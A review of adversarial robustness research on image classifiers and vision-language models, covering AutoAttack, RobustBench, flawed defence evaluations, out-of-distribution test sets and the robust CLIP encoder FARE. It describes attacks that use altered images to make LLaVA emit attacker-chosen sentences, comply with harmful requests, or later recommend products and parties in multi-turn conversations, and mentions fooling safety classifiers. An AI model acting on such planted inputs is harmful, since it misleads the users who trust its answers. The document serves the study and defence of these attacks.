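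Some errors in published robust accuracy were large enough to reverse the ranking of models. A network by Wang and Zhang had a published figure of 66.9%, nearly 20 points above that of Madry and colleagues' network. AutoAttack reduced it to 26.93%, 17 points below the Madry network's accuracy under the same attack.

For a few networks, certificates prove a minimum robust accuracy, which limits how much AutoAttack can overestimate it. One network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had a robust accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 93.32%. For a CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench, the two figures are 32.64% and 32.24%. AutoAttack's estimates are therefore too high by at most 0.64 and 0.40 percentage points. But the developers trained these networks to be easy to certify, which may also make them easy to attack, so the small gaps are only weak evidence that AutoAttack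 is as accurate on other models.

### RobustBench and its current leaders

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which the maintainers run on submitted models themselves. It also shows the lowest robust accuracy found with any other attack.

RobustBench requires a model to meet three conditions. Its gradients must not be zero in general, which excludes defences that round the input. It must always give the same output for the same input. It must not run an optimization procedure while classifying, because that makes it very hard for attackers to compute gradients. Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks without becoming much more robust. However, the rules also exclude some useful methods, such as randomized smoothing.

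The rules do not catch every unreliable result, so AutoAttack also has a warning flag. Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it has less information than the white-box, gradient-based attacks and should not normally do better. If it lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after those attacks have finished, AutoAttack warns that the final robust accuracy may still be too high. The idea came from a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced it to 7.40%.

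In 2021 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against l_infinity changes of 8/255 was 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, gives the best as 75.28%. That model uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of a network that is already adversarially trained. But Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, while RobustBench uses the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. An adaptive attack has reduced the MeanSparse model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, which places it second on RobustBench. The network that MeanSparse was added to ranks first, at 73.71%.

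The same reversal occurs in other entries. The table compares networks with and without an added defence. SODEF, in the last row, adds a layer that solves a differential equation.

| Test set and addition | Network without it, best known attack | Network with it, AutoAttack | Network with it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
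| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, SODEF | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases AutoAttack shows a gain and the best known attack shows a loss. All these figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the additions do harm, but they leave no good evidence that the additions help. RobustBench flags the SODEF result as potentially unreliable but does not flag any of the MeanSparse results, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a result is reliable.

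The rise from 66.56% to 73.71% appears to be real progress, and it came from adversarial training with larger networks and more data. The leading network's developers used 300 million synthetic images. According to Bunzel, the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinary classifiers. The fairest comparison is with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, but for about half the models Bunzel had to use a network with a similar architecture. The last column leaves out those models.

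| Test set and limit | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, same or similar architecture | Clean accuracy lost, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
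| ImageNet, l_infinity, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the first row's category have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%. That is a difference of less than six points, but it means more than twelve times as many errors on unaltered images. (Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One puts the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model at 64%, which is impossible given RobustBench's entries.)

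Adversarial training has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a study of 326 ImageNet models, found that it also made performance more uneven across classes. The RobustBench paper reports that low confidence was a less reliable sign of an out-of-distribution image in CIFAR-10 models trained against l_infinity attacks than in ordinary models. A developer who makes a model more robust to attacks may therefore worsen its handling of out-of-distribution images, the other failure that Hein's group studies.

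### Defences that adapt to each input

Some defences alter the image or the network with each classification. RobustBench excludes these defences, but their inventors have often tested them with AutoAttack anyway. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) designed separate attacks for nine of them. The table covers the eight tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

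| What the defence does | Reported robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Underlying network alone | Computing time compared with that network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a differential-equation layer (SODEF) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Alters the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
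| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Applies a learned correction in one step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| Removes what a second network takes for an attack | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Restores structure typical of natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

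Four of the defences did worse than the network they were supposed to protect, though some of the losses are only a point or two and may not show real harm. The only large gain, from 0 to 33.7%, still leaves a model less robust than Madry and colleagues' 2018 network, at 176 times the computation.

The figures were inflated partly because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. Several inventors had attacked the underlying network and then tested the full defence on the resulting images. If the underlying network is fairly robust, most of those images are unaltered. For SODEF, this procedure gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead kept the altered images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the underlying network, the figure fell to 52.2%.

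The defence that raises a network's confidence in its first answer does not change that answer, so a wrong answer stays wrong. It only disrupts attacks that use confidence scores. Under RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

All of this was done with existing kinds of attack. If a defence includes a step with no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute the gradient of a simpler function, often one that leaves the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The difficulty is finding the right combination of techniques for each defence, so a fixed test cannot replace one built for that defence.

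### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, shows how large the difference can be. It gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. It needs no adversarial training, and attacks on it often produce recognisable features of the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of robustness.

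*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), which Hein co-authored, tested the defence on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack but only 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. The defence's rule for combining the layers' predictions masked the gradients, so the researchers attacked a version that simply averaged the predictions. The resulting images reduced the real defence's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Taking the better of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD for each image brought it to 10.9%. Sampling error from using only 100 images cannot explain a drop of about 50 points.

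Zhang and colleagues found a warning sign when they applied the check from Brendel's group, in which every input is certain to have an adversarial example. The defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. RobustBench's rules would also have excluded the defence because it is random.

An earlier version of the paper, written by four of the researchers without Hein's group, had a bug in its attack code that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. An attack proves that a defence failed only if someone also checks that the altered image is within the limit. For the corrected PGD attack, the researchers saved the altered images and tested them with a separate program.

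### Detectable attacks and other kinds of change

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack's changes are unrealistically strong. They trained a simple detector to recognise altered images by their frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10 it caught every image that AutoAttack had altered, so a system with such a detector would stop AutoAttack almost completely. It missed 53% of the images altered by DeepFool and 43% of those altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, both of which look for the smallest change that fools the model.

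However, the detector also caught every image altered by PGD and by two simpler gradient attacks, so the problem is not specific to AutoAttack. All these attacks may use the full distance that the threat model allows, and they were not designed to avoid detection, since Lorenz and colleagues aimed them at the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both at once, so the detector and the classifier together form a new defence that needs its own adaptive attack. The objection is right that AutoAttack is a poor model of an attacker who is unaware of a detector, but robust accuracy depends on every image in the ball, including those that the detector would miss.

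A more serious limitation is the focus on changes within a small l_p ball. Croce and colleagues concede in the RobustBench paper that robustness to such changes is "necessary but not sufficient", and that a good result does not guarantee safety in actual use. MultiRobustBench, a separate ranking, tests CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including elastic distortions and changes of colour, at 20 strengths each. Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, reports in the review *AUTO-ART* that the models in the original MultiRobustBench study did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging of these attacks.

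## What test sets and trained models show, from ImageNet to vision-language models

A badly checked test set can make a good detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) images look worse than it is. For an ImageNet classifier, an OOD test image should show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the test counts a confident answer as a mistake. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through 400 random images from each of the most common OOD test sets and found that many showed an ImageNet class.

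### Contaminated test sets and NINCO

| OOD test set | Share of images that show an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is visible from the labels. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases an ImageNet object appears in the picture, like an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky". Such images penalise strong models in particular. One test image shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. A strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and this counted as an error. A weaker one guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and this counted as correctly rejecting the image.

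Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect with the false positive rate, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of ImageNet images. They compared two detectors on the same network, one based on plain confidence and the other on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features in the network lie from those of the training classes. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the false positive rate by 25.6 percentage points for confidence and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning widened the gap between the two detectors but did not change which one did better.

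The group's replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The authors inspected every image themselves, with the five ImageNet classes that a strong classifier rated most likely shown beside it as a reminder. They left out doubtful cases. For instance, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet's orangutan class gives the Latin name of the Bornean species but also the general word "orangutan".

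On NINCO, the best detector combined the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. It still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which were often misclassified as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which were confused with bagels. The same distance often did worse with other classifiers, and only a few methods improved on plain confidence fairly consistently. The ranking of detection methods on one classifier therefore does not reliably predict their ranking on another.

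Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple artificial images. With one modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image, while a detector based only on the network's confidence rejected them all. A broken or covered camera can produce such images, so this failure matters more in practice than a few points of average performance. The average over NINCO's classes does not estimate a detector's error rate in actual use, because the researchers chose the classes for difficulty and variety.

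Other researchers have adopted the test set. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it reliable because of the manual inspection, and also describes ImageNet-OOD, a newer hand-curated set with 31,807 images. Hein's group has built two more test sets for systematic errors. Spurious ImageNet contains pictures of things that often accompany a class, but without the class itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. It tests whether a classifier reports the class anyway. DASH-B tests vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It asks about objects that are missing from a picture but that models tend to report there.

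### Training against several kinds of change

The group has also tried to train models that fail less. Adversarial training against one kind of change to an image often leaves a model vulnerable to another. Training can cover several kinds by attacking every image in the l_infinity, l_2 and l_1 balls, but this takes about three times as much computation as training against one. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, avoided most of this extra computation by using the geometric result behind their certificates for all l_p norms. The result suggests that training against l_1 and l_infinity attacks should also protect against l_2 attacks. This is only a plausible approximation for deep networks, so they tested it.

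Croce and Hein's method attacks each batch of images in either the l_1 or the l_infinity ball, choosing more often the one where the model currently does worse. If the model errs on 60% of images under l_1 attacks and on 40% under l_infinity attacks, the method uses l_1 for 60% of the batches. They started from networks already robust to one kind of change and trained them for only three more passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet.

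| Network | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, before | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10, after | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, before | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet, after | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% |

The perturbation limits are the usual ones for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they are 4/255 in l_infinity, 2 in l_2 and 255 in l_1. Robustness to l_1 attacks improved greatly, but the CIFAR-10 network lost 11.3 points of l_infinity robustness. On a smaller network, a pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 466 seconds for training that attacks in all three balls. Both methods reached 42.2% robust accuracy against the three types of perturbation together.

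Some of the robustness extended to attacks not used in training. Croce and Hein tested eight of these, including patches, artificial fog and elastic distortions. Against the worst of the eight for each image, a network trained with their method kept 15.9% accuracy, while one trained only against l_infinity attacks kept 2.0%.

A network's architecture also affects its robustness. A vision transformer usually begins by cutting the image into separate squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, uses squares of 4 by 4. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this step with a short stack of convolutions, small filters that slide over the image so that neighbouring windows overlap. They trained a small ConvNeXt with and without the change, using only l_infinity attacks. The new first layers raised robust accuracy from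 48.6 to 49.5% against l_infinity attacks, from 38.0 to 48.4% against l_2 attacks, and from 14.9 to 24.5% against l_1 attacks. They do not know why the gain is so much larger for the attacks not used in training.

Most of the progress against l_infinity attacks came from the training procedure. Singh and colleagues started from a normally trained classifier, distorted the training images heavily and trained for longer. Together, these changes raised the modified ConvNeXt's accuracy under attack from 37.6 to 49.5%. Their best small and large models reached 50.2 and 56.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255, 5.8 and 2.8 points above earlier models of similar size. Like the paper on randomized smoothing, this one acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy.

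The group has also used robust ImageNet classifiers as a starting point for robust segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Another 2023 study that Hein co-wrote found that sharpness, meaning how much a network's loss rises after small changes to its weights, is a poor predictor of how well modern networks generalise.

### Robust CLIP

Training a large vision-language model from scratch to resist attacks would be very expensive, but many of these models share one component, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" get similar embeddings, so CLIP can classify an image by finding the class description whose embedding is closest to the image's. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open vision-language models, pass CLIP's image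 embeddings to a language model. An attacker who can disturb these embeddings can therefore control what the language model receives.

An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the image encoder to match altered ImageNet pictures with their class names. This distorts the embeddings of things outside those classes. It can also change an embedding's length, because the matching depends only on direction. LLaVA uses both length and direction, so its answers get worse with this encoder.

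Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, dropped the class names. In their method, FARE, the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ supplies the target, and the new encoder $\phi$ learns to give every altered image the embedding that the unaltered image had before:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

The unaltered image $x_i$ is one of the allowed choices of $z$, so if the loss is small, the new encoder gives ordinary images almost the same embeddings as the old one. A developer can then put it into LLaVA without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small shift in the embedding has little effect on classification. A shift of 1% of the embedding's length changes its similarity to any text by at most 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training took two passes through ImageNet, or about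 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

The table gives results on unaltered images and under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The number after each method's name is the limit used in its training. LLaVA answered the questions and wrote the captions. The classification figures are averages over 13 data sets for CLIP alone. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the captions match ones written by people and can exceed 100.

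| Image encoder | Questions: unaltered | Questions: attacked | Classification: unaltered | Classification: attacked | Captions: unaltered | Captions: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

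With the same training limit, FARE is about as robust as TeCoA on question answering and classification. Its main advantage is that it harms ordinary performance less, though it still does some harm. On a test of whether LLaVA reports objects that are not in the picture, the score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 76.3 with the more robust version of FARE.

Some attacks make LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded, even at the smaller perturbation limit of 2/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, none succeeded at either limit. However, 150 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and a better attack might succeed more often, so Schlarmann and colleagues go too far in concluding that such attacks are "no longer possible".

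They also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At an attack strength of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 15 with FARE, compared with 12 and 13 without an attack. FARE thus removed most of the attack's effect, but it could not stop the language model from complying with requests it would have accepted anyway.

Two tests from outside the group, both published in 2026, confirm that FARE gives partial robustness. In one, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured FARE's average accuracy on four question-answering sets as 48.1% without an attack, 29.0% under attack at 2/255 and 23.6% at 4/255. Their own method, which also uses image captions in training, was only about one point better under attack.

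In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested FARE against perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used in its training. Average accuracy on questions fell from 48.5 to 25.9% under a single attack and to 14.2% under a stronger sequence of attacks. Attacks that force a chosen sentence again largely succeeded. Malik and colleagues attribute these failures to the requirement that FARE's new embeddings stay close to CLIP's. An encoder trained without that requirement, against attacks on a huge collection of images and texts, scored 25.9% under the stronger sequence. However, it needed far more training than FARE, and they had to train LLaVA to work with it. Both teams were promoting rival methods and retrained FARE themselves, so neither result is a neutral test of the encoder that Hein's group released.

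### Text, similarity and long conversations

FARE protects only the image encoder. In work presented at NeurIPS 2025, members of the group and outside colleagues applied the same idea to CLIP's text encoder, so that small spelling changes affect a text's embedding less. A paper at the SaTML conference that year used robust CLIP encoders to measure how similar two images look. The resulting similarity scores were harder to manipulate and also agreed better with human judgements.

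Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, showed that a slightly altered image can influence a conversation long after the user has uploaded it. The model answers normally until the user raises a particular topic, then gives the answer the attacker wanted. In the experiments, it recommended a stock, a political party, a phone or a car that does not exist, sometimes with invented reasons. The attack worked to varying degrees on three recent open models and could still succeed after more than 25 unrelated exchanges. The same images also worked on two models that other developers had derived from one of those three.

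The attacker needs access to the internals of the model or of the public model it was derived from, and Schlarmann and Hein did not show that the attack works on models available only through a company's interface. But a modest average success rate does little to reduce the risk, because an attacker can test images in advance and post only those that work.

### The case for this research as AI safety

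The argument for treating this research as AI safety depends on three claims: AI systems will face hostile or unfamiliar inputs, failures on those inputs can be severe, and lessons from small changes to images carry over to more capable systems.

AI systems will very likely meet such inputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists real attackers as a reason to study defences, and anyone can now post an image that a stranger will show to a chatbot. Unfamiliar inputs can also arise without an attacker. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied everyday distortions to the images in two tests of vision-language models. In the test that depends more on vision, a mild frosted-glass blur lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 points, and the worst distortions lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

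How serious a failure is depends on what the system controls, which the group's experiments do not measure. Confusing a donut with a bagel is harmless, and a bad stock tip does harm only if the user follows it. Saxena and colleagues mention driving and medical diagnosis as uses where errors could be dangerous, but a wrong answer in a benchmark is several steps away from an accident. The claim that these failures are serious is most convincing when the classifier is a safeguard, such as a model that screens another model's answers for dangerous content, because an attacker who fools it gets the content it was supposed to block.

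Whether the lessons carry over to language models is much more controversial. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that even robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and argue that the corresponding problems for language models are harder in every respect. In image classification, each input has a correct label, so researchers can test whether a small change makes the classifier get it wrong. A chatbot should never give dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on the changes an attacker may make. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether a response is harmful, but that model can be wrong or open to attack itself.

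Rando and colleagues also note that people still found better attacks on language models than automated searches did. This is a serious problem for building an AutoAttack for chatbots, because a fixed automatic test is useful only if it finds most of the failures. A more basic obstacle to certificates is that a proof must specify exactly which inputs it covers and which outputs count as failures. The everyday distortions that did the most damage in VLM-RobustBench, such as stretching and resampling, also lie largely outside the small l_p balls that most of the group's defences address.

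Images remain continuous inputs when a language model reads them, and Robust CLIP shows that adversarial training still helps there, even against images designed to elicit harmful answers. Careful evaluation has spread further, to attacks that make language models comply with harmful requests. JailbreakBench (2024) is a public benchmark for these attacks. Five of the eight RobustBench authors worked on it, as did Florian Tramèr, one of the critics behind the position paper, but Hein did not. The benchmark sets a list of 100 harmful behaviours and a common way of judging the answers, and it collects the prompts used so that others can repeat the tests. This makes results comparable, which was also RobustBench's purpose.

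The group's N-gram perplexity threat model (2025), which Hein developed with Jonas Geiping and others, is meant to supply the missing limit on the attacker. It allows a prompt only if its short word sequences are common enough in a very large collection of ordinary text, and it also counts the computation that an attack uses. Under these rules, known attacks succeeded less often against recent safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. The limit helps compare attacks, as the l_p ball does for images, but it is a weaker substitute because it allows any request written in ordinary English, whereas a small change to a photograph leaves the correct label the same.
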